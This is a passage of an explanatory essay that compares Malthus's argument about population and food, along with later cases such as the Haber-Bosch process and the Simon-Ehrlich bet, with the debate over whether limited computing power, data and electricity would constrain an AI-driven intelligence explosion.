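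Malthus's theory was also hard to disprove. He inferred that the checks on population were weak where it grew quickly and strong where it grew slowly. China was an awkward case because travellers reported that nearly everyone there married early, yet Adam Smith believed that the population was not growing. Malthus suggested that famine and the abandonment of infants must make up the difference. He may have been right, but he reached this conclusion by assuming the theory that China's case might have tested.

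### A distant limit or a constant pressure

Condorcet had raised the objection himself. In his chapter on the tenth epoch, he predicted that a smaller piece of land would yield more useful food, that farmers would grow on each soil the crops that met the most needs for the least labour, and that manufacturers would use less raw material. The same ground would support more people, and each of them would work less and live better. But better-supplied generations would also be larger, and he thought people might eventually outnumber their means of living. He asked whether society would then decline or swing for ever "between good and evil".

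He gave three answers. The first was that such a time was clearly very remote. The second was that nobody could say whether it would come at all, because people would by then have knowledge that his own generation could scarcely imagine, and he wondered how far they might take the art of "converting the elements of life" into things they could use. The third was that if a limit did arrive, people would by then understand that their duty was to give children happiness as well as existence, so they would have fewer of them. This last answer concerns human choice, which a later section covers.

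Malthus replied in his eighth chapter, where he quoted Condorcet's passage about oscillation and called it "justly drawn". He said he disagreed with Condorcet only about when the description would apply. He thought the time when people outnumber their means of subsistence had "long since arrived", and that the resulting misery had existed throughout recorded history and would continue unless human nature changed physically.

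The two men also had different kinds of limit in mind. Condorcet expected trouble to start when the earth could produce no more food. Malthus allowed that the earth's produce might increase for ever and exceed any quantity one could name, but he argued that population would still outgrow it. He wrote that a country's harvest could grow from one unit to a million without any period in which most of its people were free from distress over food. He made the same criticism of Robert Wallace, who had expected no difficulty until people had cultivated the whole earth like a garden.

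Malthus conceded that his objection to Condorcet would fail if population would outgrow food only in the distant future, as Condorcet believed. In that case, he wrote, the difficulty should not dampen anyone's enthusiasm for a more equal society, and people could fairly leave it to providence.

### The world before 1800

Malthus claimed that the pressure had always been at work, and economists have turned that claim into a model. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, write income per worker as:

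y = (A × X ÷ L)^α

Here A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters. Land is fixed, as computing power may be in AI research. Income falls as L rises, because more people share the same fields. Each adult spends a fraction γ of their income y on raising children, and each child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is γ × y ÷ ρ. The population stops changing when that number is 1, which happens when income equals ρ ÷ γ. This income doesn't depend on technology or land, so better farming cannot make people richer in the long run.

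For example, let α be one half, and start with 100 workers whose income is stable at 1. If technology suddenly becomes twice as good, income jumps to 1.41. The next generation has 141 workers with an income of 1.19, and the one after that has 168 workers with an income of 1.09. As the population approaches 200, income falls back toward 1, so the invention's only lasting effect is a larger population. This simple version leaves out the possibility that more people also produce more ideas, which the economist Michael Kremer had already studied in 1993.

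The model predicts that before industrialization, places with better land or technology had denser populations but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and measured technology mainly by how long ago each region took up farming. In 1500, a country whose farming history was 1% longer had about 1.1% more people per square kilometre. Land that was 1% more productive supported about 0.6% more. The effects on income per person were roughly a tenth as large and were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

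Early farming and dense population might have shared a cause. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate, a number fixed before anyone farmed. The link between early farming and density remained. They could not repeat the test for income because historical income figures exist for too few countries.

Those income figures are also the weakest part of the evidence. Most come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated that income per person in western Europe rose from $450 in the year 1 to $1,232 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Gregory Clark rejects such estimates in *The Logic of the Malthusian*, arguing that the average person in the farming societies of 1800 lived no better than remote ancestors had, and perhaps worse. In *The Malthus delusion*, the economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson (2008) complained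 that Clark dismissed Maddison's work for being inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. The complaint is fair, since a theory cannot be used to reject the data that might refute it. Ashraf and Galor had the opposite worry, that Maddison might have filled gaps by assuming that incomes stagnated. Maddison denied it, and their results survived several checks for this problem.

England has better records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compared the real (price-adjusted) wages of unskilled building workers with the size of the population from 1250 onwards. For the years after 1540, it used population figures reconstructed by E. A. Wrigley and other historians. The results illustrate Malthus's theory very well. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered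 and real wages fell again. In 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

This pattern broke in the seventeenth century, when England's population and wages began to rise together, which the model allows only if productivity is improving. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Their estimates imply that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, whereas Clark's series had implied that it was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

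Research on occupations supports the earlier date. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2016), in *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, compiled the first continuous record of how British men divided between farming and other work before 1800. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, a later version of this research found that farming's share of workers was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long decline around 1600. Workers can leave farming only if the remaining farmers, or farmers abroad, can feed them.

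Bouscasse and colleagues also found that population responded weakly to income. When real income doubled, population growth rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to recover half of its loss. Earlier studies had estimated 107 and 431 years. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously* reports the same for pre-industrial Europe in general, where higher wages led to faster population growth, but not by enough to stop wages from rising when technology improved.

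A rough calculation shows why the speed matters. Suppose α is one half, so that population growth of 4% a decade cancels productivity growth of 2%. If the population starts out stable, wages have to roughly double before people have enough extra children to produce that 4%. Even very slow progress could therefore keep wages well above their old level for as long as it continued.

The population pressure Malthus described was real before 1800, but it worked over centuries and did not hold wages at bare subsistence. He had reason to think otherwise, because English wages stagnated during the eighteenth century, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to very rapid population growth. He described his own lifetime fairly well, but the mechanism was weakening as he wrote. After 1760, coal and steam began to replace energy from the land, such as firewood and fodder for horses, and land became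 a less important input to the economy.

### What happened to the two ratios

The first British census, in 1801, counted about 10.5 million people, about 50 percent more than Malthus had assumed. By 1901 the population had grown about three and a half times, to 37 million, which was less than the fivefold increase he had allowed for the food supply. Real wages had risen greatly, and British farms no longer limited how much food the country had. After Parliament repealed the main taxes on imported grain in 1846, railways and steamships brought in wheat from North America, Russia, Argentina, India and Australia. By the eve of the First World War, Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat. But in Ireland, then under the same government, the potato famine of 1845 to 1852 killed about a million people.

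Trade could relieve Britain but not the whole world, so the global figures are a better test. There were about one billion people in 1800, and there are about 8.3 billion now. Good worldwide statistics on food begin in 1961. These are rounded figures from the United Nations and its Food and Agriculture Organization:

| | 1961 | 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.1 billion | 8.0 billion | 2.6 times |
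| Cereal harvest | 0.88 billion tonnes | 3.1 billion tonnes | 3.5 times |
| Cereal yield per hectare | 1.4 tonnes | 4.2 tonnes | 3 times |
| Food supply per person per day | 2,200 kilocalories | 3,000 kilocalories | 1.4 times |

Almost all of this increase came from higher yields, since the area under cereals grew by little more than a tenth. The last row is an average of what was available, and many people got far less. The Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that 673 million people, about 8% of the world, were undernourished in 2024. Poverty and war explain much more of this hunger than the total food supply does, since 3,000 kilocalories a day were available for each person.

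Malthus's calculation for the whole earth ends in 2023, 225 years after 1798. He began with a billion people, close to the true figure. By 2023 the world had 8.1 billion people, not the 512 billion in his calculation. He had allowed food to grow tenfold at most. If people in 1798 ate about as much as the average person in 1961, the total food supply had grown about elevenfold, so his generous estimate was close.

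Malthus was much further off about the pattern of growth. When a quantity grows by equal amounts, its percentage growth keeps falling. Under his series, food could have risen by only about a third between 1961 and 2022, but the cereal harvest alone rose by 250%. Farmers were adding more food each decade when he expected the additions to be running out.

Food stayed ahead of population partly because population grew more slowly than in Malthus's table. World population never doubled in 25 years, and its growth slowed as birth rates fell. But it still grew eightfold, and feeding it took resources that Malthus had not counted. Farmers settled the grasslands of the Americas and Australia, merchants moved grain between continents, plant breeders developed better varieties, and chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air.

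### Wheat and nitrogen

In September 1898, a century after the *Essay*, the chemist William Crookes gave the presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He warned that the world's wheat-eating peoples were running out of new land to plough and that demand would exceed supply by about 1931. An average acre of wheat yielded 12.7 bushels. Raising that to 20 would remove the danger, but Crookes calculated that the increase would take about 12 million tons of nitrate fertiliser a year. The main source was a desert in Chile, and he expected its deposits to last only a few decades.

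Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but plants, which need it to make proteins, cannot use it in that form because the two atoms in each molecule are bound too tightly. Something must first split the molecule and combine the nitrogen with another element, which chemists call fixing. Bacteria on the roots of beans and clover do this slowly, and farmers had long relied on them and on manure. Crookes told his audience that chemists would have to learn to fix nitrogen from the air on a large scale. He went further than Malthus by identifying the scarce input and saying what would replace it.

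The German chemist Fritz Haber found a practical way to make ammonia, which can be turned into fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen can combine to form two of ammonia. The difficulty was making enough ammonia quickly enough. The reaction gives off heat, so a low temperature favours ammonia, but the reaction is then very slow. At a high temperature the reaction is fast, but most of the ammonia breaks up again. Haber used high pressure, which favours ammonia because four molecules of gas become two, and a metal catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. He also removed the ammonia as it formed and recirculated the unused gas. In 1909 his apparatus produced a small, steady flow of ammonia.

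Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had to make Haber's process work on an industrial scale. Haber's best catalysts were too rare or too dangerous, so Bosch's colleagues tested thousands of alternatives and settled on a cheap one based on iron. Hot hydrogen under pressure made steel vessels brittle until they burst, so Bosch lined them with soft iron and drilled holes in the outer wall to let the hydrogen escape. The first factory opened at Oppau in 1913, fifteen years after Crookes's speech. During the First World War, Germany used the process to make explosives.

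This is close to what Condorcet had imagined when he wrote about converting the elements of life. But in 1931 the world had too much wheat, and its price had collapsed, partly because of the Depression and partly because supply had grown, without much help from synthetic nitrogen. Farmers had ploughed more of Canada, Argentina and Australia than Crookes thought possible, partly because breeders had produced wheat that ripened before the northern frosts. Tractors were also replacing horses, which freed land that had been used to grow their feed.

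Synthetic fertiliser had its greatest effect after 1950, when it became cheap and breeders developed crops that could use more of it. Traditional wheat grows tall and falls over when heavily fertilised. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug and his colleagues bred short, stiff varieties that could carry heavier heads of grain, and farmers in India and Pakistan adopted them in the 1960s. By common estimates, nearly half of the world's people now depend on food grown with nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process.

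Crookes was therefore right about the scarce input and its replacement, but wrong about the date. His case shows that relieving one constraint can create dependence on another. Farming today needs less land per person than in 1798, but far more fuel. Ammonia factories, for example, get most of their hydrogen, and much of their energy, from natural gas and coal. Nitrogen that crops do not absorb also washes into rivers and feeds algae, which use up the oxygen that fish need.

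### A bet on five metals

New land, trade and chemistry had repeatedly prevented the shortages that people forecast, so some economists came to expect that they always would. The economist Julian Simon bet on this against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968). In 1980, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

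Simon won easily. *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the real price of the metals had fallen by 36% by October 1990. Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* The sum is more than 36% of $1,000 because it was paid in 1990 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by well over half. Many people have since treated the result as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity.

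*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5%. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for the price of these metals. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s, but only four of the ten that began in the 1990s.

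These percentages are less reliable than they look because ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine years of prices. The 99 periods therefore contain only about as much independent information as ten or eleven separate decades. The data also end near the peak of a commodity price boom, and Ehrlich's best ten-year period was 1998 to 2008. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Simon would have won a single bet over the entire twentieth century.

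Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time if war years are left out. Wars raise metal prices regardless of how much ore is in the ground, but anyone who bets in advance has to accept the risk of war, so this figure doesn't measure how often Simon would have won the bet he and Ehrlich agreed to. Pooley and Tupy also found that the working time needed to buy the basket of metals fell by 87.2% over 119 years.

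That long fall is compatible with Ehrlich winning most of the shorter bets. The original bet used prices adjusted for inflation, which compare metals with other goods. If the prices of metals and other goods rise together while wages rise faster, the inflation-adjusted price of metals stays the same, but an hour's work buys more of them. Working time is the better measure of whether scarcity is making people poorer, which was Malthus's concern, while the inflation-adjusted price better shows whether metals are becoming harder to supply than other goods.

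Neither measure isolates scarcity over a single decade. Metal prices also respond to recessions, speculation and producers' cartels. An international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985, halfway through the bet. Simon also took on more risk than the result suggests. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something without owning it and profits if its price falls. Simon could gain at most the full value of the metals, if they became worthless, but his potential losses from a shortage had no limit.

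## Computing power as the scarce input in AI research

Computing power is the scarce input in the AI debate, as food was in the debate on human perfectibility. The equations for automated research left out the compute that AI researchers need to train models, run them and test ideas. If compute grows too slowly, millions of artificial researchers might achieve little more than a few thousand human ones.

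### The objection and the best reply

Researchers can rarely tell whether an idea will improve an AI model without testing it. They usually train one model with the change and another without it, then compare them. These experiments take a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models.

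The number of researchers, by contrast, could rise very quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if AI systems reached expert level and needed no more computing power than they do now. The company's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day for a person. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would be hundreds of times the number of researchers at the leading AI companies.

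Nobody can multiply the supply of chips by hundreds in a few months. Each AI researcher a company adds would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. If good ideas are easy to come up with but testing them takes a lot of compute, most of these researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

The best reply is that researchers can learn more from each experiment by thinking more and better. A careful researcher finds bugs before starting a large run, stops a failing run early, and chooses the test that rules out the most possibilities. Researchers can also test an idea on small models and use the results to predict how it would work in a large one. They already do this for some questions, and millions of AIs doing research might learn to do it for many more.

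Forethought, a research organisation, adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them. But the number of useful experiments stays the same if researchers must test ideas on models close to the best available and those models grow as algorithms improve.

### How far one input can replace another

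Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds back output. For research that gives equal weight to compute, K, and labour, L, a standard formula is:

effective research effort = (½ × K^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

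Suppose K and L both start at 1, compute stays fixed, and research labour grows to 100. If σ is 2, then s is ½. The square root of 100 is 10, its average with 1 is 5.5, and squaring that gives an effort of about 30. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1. The reciprocal of 100 is 0.01, its average with 1 is 0.505, and the reciprocal of that gives an effort of 1.98. Adding more labour brings the average closer to 0.5 but never below it, so effort can't more than double.

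| Increase in research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 times | 100 times | Just under 2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

The limit rises quickly as σ approaches 1. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That is a real bottleneck, but it would still allow a year of progress to fit into about 12 days.

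The elasticity also determines whether progress can keep accelerating. In the earlier example of automated research, λ was 0.75 and β was 0.5, giving an exponent r of 1.25, so progress accelerated. That result still holds in the long run if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, only half of λ counts, so r falls to 0.875 and progress fades. If σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and r falls to 0.5, as if the workforce had stopped growing.

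### What four companies' spending implies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity for AI research, using companies' responses to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should use much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace researchers, but hardly any more if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

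Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a commercial database and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. DeepMind and OpenAI published financial statements that show their spending on staff in some years. For the other observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

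The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was estimated in two ways. The raw-compute version treats all research compute as equally useful, whatever the size of the leading models. Its estimate is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and a software-only explosion would be possible.

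The frontier-experiment version assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models. It estimates how many experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

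Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with researchers.

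Both estimates are fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute in 2024 for every three on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine units of experimental compute for every unit of final training. If the true ratio changed over time, both results could be distorted, but a constant error would not matter because the calculation depends on proportional changes.

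This assumption weakens the frontier-experiment version most. If research compute is always one third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes, yet the calculation is supposed to explain the use of that input. The calculation instead measures whether headcounts responded to prices after accounting for training compute.

The raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to the price data. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, though the margin of error includes 1. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with an even wider margin. The headcounts include staff who do no research. The data also describe companies that relied almost entirely on people, so they cannot directly show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold.

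Compute per researcher has risen enormously over the past decade, and the extra compute has kept producing better models. This is another reason to doubt that the elasticity for raw compute is far below 1. If compute and researchers were strong complements, researchers would have become the bottleneck and extra compute would have stopped helping. This argument is weaker against the frontier-experiment version, because the number of large experiments per researcher has changed much less.

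### An experiment that could decide

Later work has clarified the disagreement. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow, but that nobody yet knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though better prediction methods might make them more informative.

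In a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, appear to have run out of good ideas while they could still buy compute. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on agents and chips. Spending on human researchers had more lasting returns, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from a single run on one small task, and better agents might well do more.

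Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which a company would randomly give some research teams more labour and others more compute, and then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

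A larger increase in labour would make the trial more informative. With equal weights, doubling labour raises effort by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and managers' guesses could not reliably separate those figures. A tenfold increase, which AI labour makes affordable, would multiply effort by 4.3 if σ is 2 and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5, a difference the trial could detect much more easily. The company would also have to repeat the trial with larger models, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ over whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do.

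### Improvements that work only at scale

Compute might limit progress even if researchers needed few experiments, because some good ideas help little without it. An influential study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which seems to suggest that ideas alone can greatly advance AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where those gains came from.

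Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had less than doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains also overstated their combined effect, giving an estimate of a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of model when the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

They then compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017 and largely replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to the compute used for a leading model in 2023, an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

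Developers also learned to divide compute better between making models larger and training them on more text. This improvement, too, became more valuable with scale, and it added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally, these two improvements make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

These results make it less likely that AI researchers could test everything on small models. The Transformer was already better at small scale, but researchers running only small tests would have greatly underestimated its eventual value. Other ideas might look harmful in small models and help only in large ones. A company with fixed compute might therefore neither discover the best algorithms nor benefit from them.

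The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues accept the main finding but question what follows from it. They point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute gave them good reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some at universities already do, though nobody knows how much progress that would bring.

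### Whether AI runs out of data

AI models also need data to learn from. Language models first learned mostly from human-written text, and the supply of such text grows much more slowly than AI companies' demand.

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI predicted that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their forecast, and expected training datasets to match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They had learned that carefully filtered web pages worked better than they had assumed, and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. The original deadline has passed, and AI has kept improving.

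The revised forecast may still prove right about text. Chan and colleagues cite it when they warn that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But developers have found a partial substitute in mathematics and coding, where models learn from their own attempts after these have been checked. As with Crookes's wheat, the input really was scarce, but people found ways around the shortage.

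The substitute depends on quick, easy checking. AI research allows this in part, since agents can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, checking may require a laboratory experiment, which is slow and gives less certain results. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that already outperform them. A shortage of data could therefore hold AI back in some subjects while it advances quickly in others.

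### Chips, electricity and money

Compute is growing very fast by the standards of any other industry. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity exceeded that of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chips introduced in 2022. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the total stock of about 3.3 times a year, doubling it every seven months.

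More recent figures suggest that this growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total stock will gradually fall towards the same rate. Part of the increase comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing capacity of the chips shipped doubled.

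Electricity is the most visible physical constraint. The chips in the January estimate needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Over roughly the same period, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Computing therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so computing per unit of power at the largest sites rose by over 40% a year. Even with that gain, growth in computing still requires much more electricity.

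Money also limits the supply of computing power. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the leading companies' investment takes a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Spending cannot keep growing rapidly for long. If it started at 1% of national output and multiplied by 2.5 each year while the economy did not grow, it would reach almost 100% in five years. Cheaper chips would let capacity grow faster than spending, but someone would still have to pay for the chips, the buildings and the power.

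A company can also get more research compute by moving existing chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An owner that believed an intelligence explosion was close could move its chips within days. But the gains would stop once it had moved them all, and it would lose revenue that helps pay for new ones.

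### When AI earns the money for more chips

Fixed compute is a useful assumption for studying the next few months, but over several years AI can help increase the supply of compute. AI systems do work that customers pay for, companies spend the money on more chips, and the extra chips run more AI systems and train better ones. Some of these systems can also do research on chips, which makes each dollar buy more compute.

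*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models the whole economy around this loop and combines two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns to research. A fully automated software industry could therefore fail to produce explosive growth by itself but produce it with help from the rest of the economy.

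Their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold at a surprisingly low 13% of tasks if AI automated the same share in every part of the economy. Automating a task in chip research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary goods production, partly because returns to research have diminished less for chips than in other fields. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to singular growth within six years.

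These results assume an elasticity of 1 between the tasks that AI does and those that people still do, which means human tasks can slow growth but never cap it. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker would add less than the last as people struggled to keep up with their part of the work. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in practice. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but not that it will. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

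Something like the economic loop already operates inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that these companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors, rather than customers, fund most of their spending. Investors can speed up the loop by paying for chips before AI has earned the money, but they can stop it if they lose confidence. Feedback loops that involve factories and the wider economy may take 5 to 20 years to transform society, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, while a loop confined to software might take months.

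### Compute compared with land

Compute limits AI research in some of the ways that land limited farming in Malthus's argument. The table compares them point by point.

| | Land in Malthus's argument | Compute for AI research | Effect on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total supply | Nearly fixed once farmers occupy the good soil | Factories add to it, and the stock roughly triples each year | Weaker |
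| Needs of each worker | Everyone needs about the same amount of food | Better software lets each AI researcher use less compute | Weaker |
| Improvement | Farmers improve soil slowly | AI can help to design better chips | Weaker |
| Growth in demand | Population doubles in 25 years at the fastest | The AI workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years | Stronger |
| Durability | Good soil lasts if farmers look after it | Chips become outdated within a few years | Stronger |

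The most important difference in the objection's favour is speed. Even Malthus's unchecked population would not have doubled in the fifteen years between Crookes's speech and the first ammonia factory. Chip factories also take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started large-scale production in late 2024. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every four and a half months. At that pace, efficiency would increase 256-fold in three years. During an intelligence explosion, it would double even faster.

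Power plants can take longer still. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took about ten years to build. Gas turbines and solar farms are quicker, and a data centre can expand rapidly when chips and electricity are available. Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee, grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 200,000 in less than six months, but only because other companies had already built the factories that made its chips. Even if AI designed a perfect chip, manufacturers would need time to make it in large numbers.

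The biggest difference that counts against the objection is that gains in AI research don't automatically create demand that cancels them. Malthus expected population growth to have this effect, but companies have no need to run more AI researchers than their chips can support. An AI system without compute isn't running, so it doesn't starve as a person without food would. Faster software progress can therefore last.

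The ceiling on research effort also rises as compute grows. Suppose σ is only 0.5, research labour grows a hundredfold, and compute grows 3.3 times. Research effort then rises 6.4 times, whereas with fixed compute it could never double. In the long run, effort can grow about as fast as compute, which has grown very fast in recent years. But if useful experiments must grow in size with the largest models, new chips help only when companies use them to run additional experiments. A company that used every new chip to train a bigger model would gain compute each year but could not run more experiments at the frontier.

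The resource objection is therefore much stronger against an explosion that takes months than against one that takes a decade. Over months, the stock of chips is nearly as fixed as Malthus's land, so the explosion would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. A decade gives companies time to build factories and power plants, and AI can improve the chips and help pay for the construction with its earnings, unless people decide to prevent it. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of advanced AI, expect growth to rise dramatically if machines can do all the work of making more machines. Those machines would still need metals, energy and space.

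## Limits that exist but cannot be located

Some limits come from things people can count, such as chips, power plants and money. In the ninth chapter of his *Essay*, Malthus also argued that a limit can be real even when nobody can say where it is.

### Sheep and carnations

Condorcet cited domestic animals as evidence that the human body and mind might themselves improve over the generations. Malthus used the same evidence against him. He had heard of a maxim among livestock breeders that they could refine an animal as far as they pleased, because some offspring always have their parents' desirable qualities to a greater degree. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs. If the maxim were true, they could keep breeding until the heads and legs had shrunk almost to nothing. Malthus thought this was absurd, so he concluded that there had to be a limit, even though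 nobody could say where it was.

The smallest head that breeders can give a sheep is therefore "undefined", which Malthus thought very different from "unlimited". He could not say at what size improvement would stop, but he was confident that the head would never be as small as a rat's, however long the breeding went on. Similarly, he thought it presumptuous to claim to have seen the finest carnation that could ever grow, but said that none would ever reach the size of a large cabbage. Both predictions have held for more than two centuries.

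Malthus concluded that offspring cannot always surpass their parents, but his example shows only that they cannot keep surpassing them by the same amount. Suppose a sheep's head is 25 centimetres long, the first generation of breeding shortens it by one centimetre, and each later generation shortens it by half as much as the one before. Every generation then has a smaller head than its parents, as the maxim requires, but no head is ever shorter than 23 centimetres. The weaker conclusion was still enough for Malthus's purpose.

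He also considered an obvious reply, that a carnation as large as a cabbage would fall over. He answered that people know this only from experience of how weak carnation stalks are, and that other materials of the same size could support such a head. He wanted to show that all knowledge of limits comes from experience, but his answer also implies that the limit depends on the strength of the stalk. Borlaug's wheat had short, stiff stalks, which moved its limit.

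Malthus accepted that selective breeding could probably make people somewhat larger, stronger or more beautiful, although he doubted whether intellect could pass from parent to child. He did not expect anyone to try, because it would condemn the "bad specimens" to celibacy. He thought Condorcet had confused a small improvement whose limit is unknown with one that has no limit.

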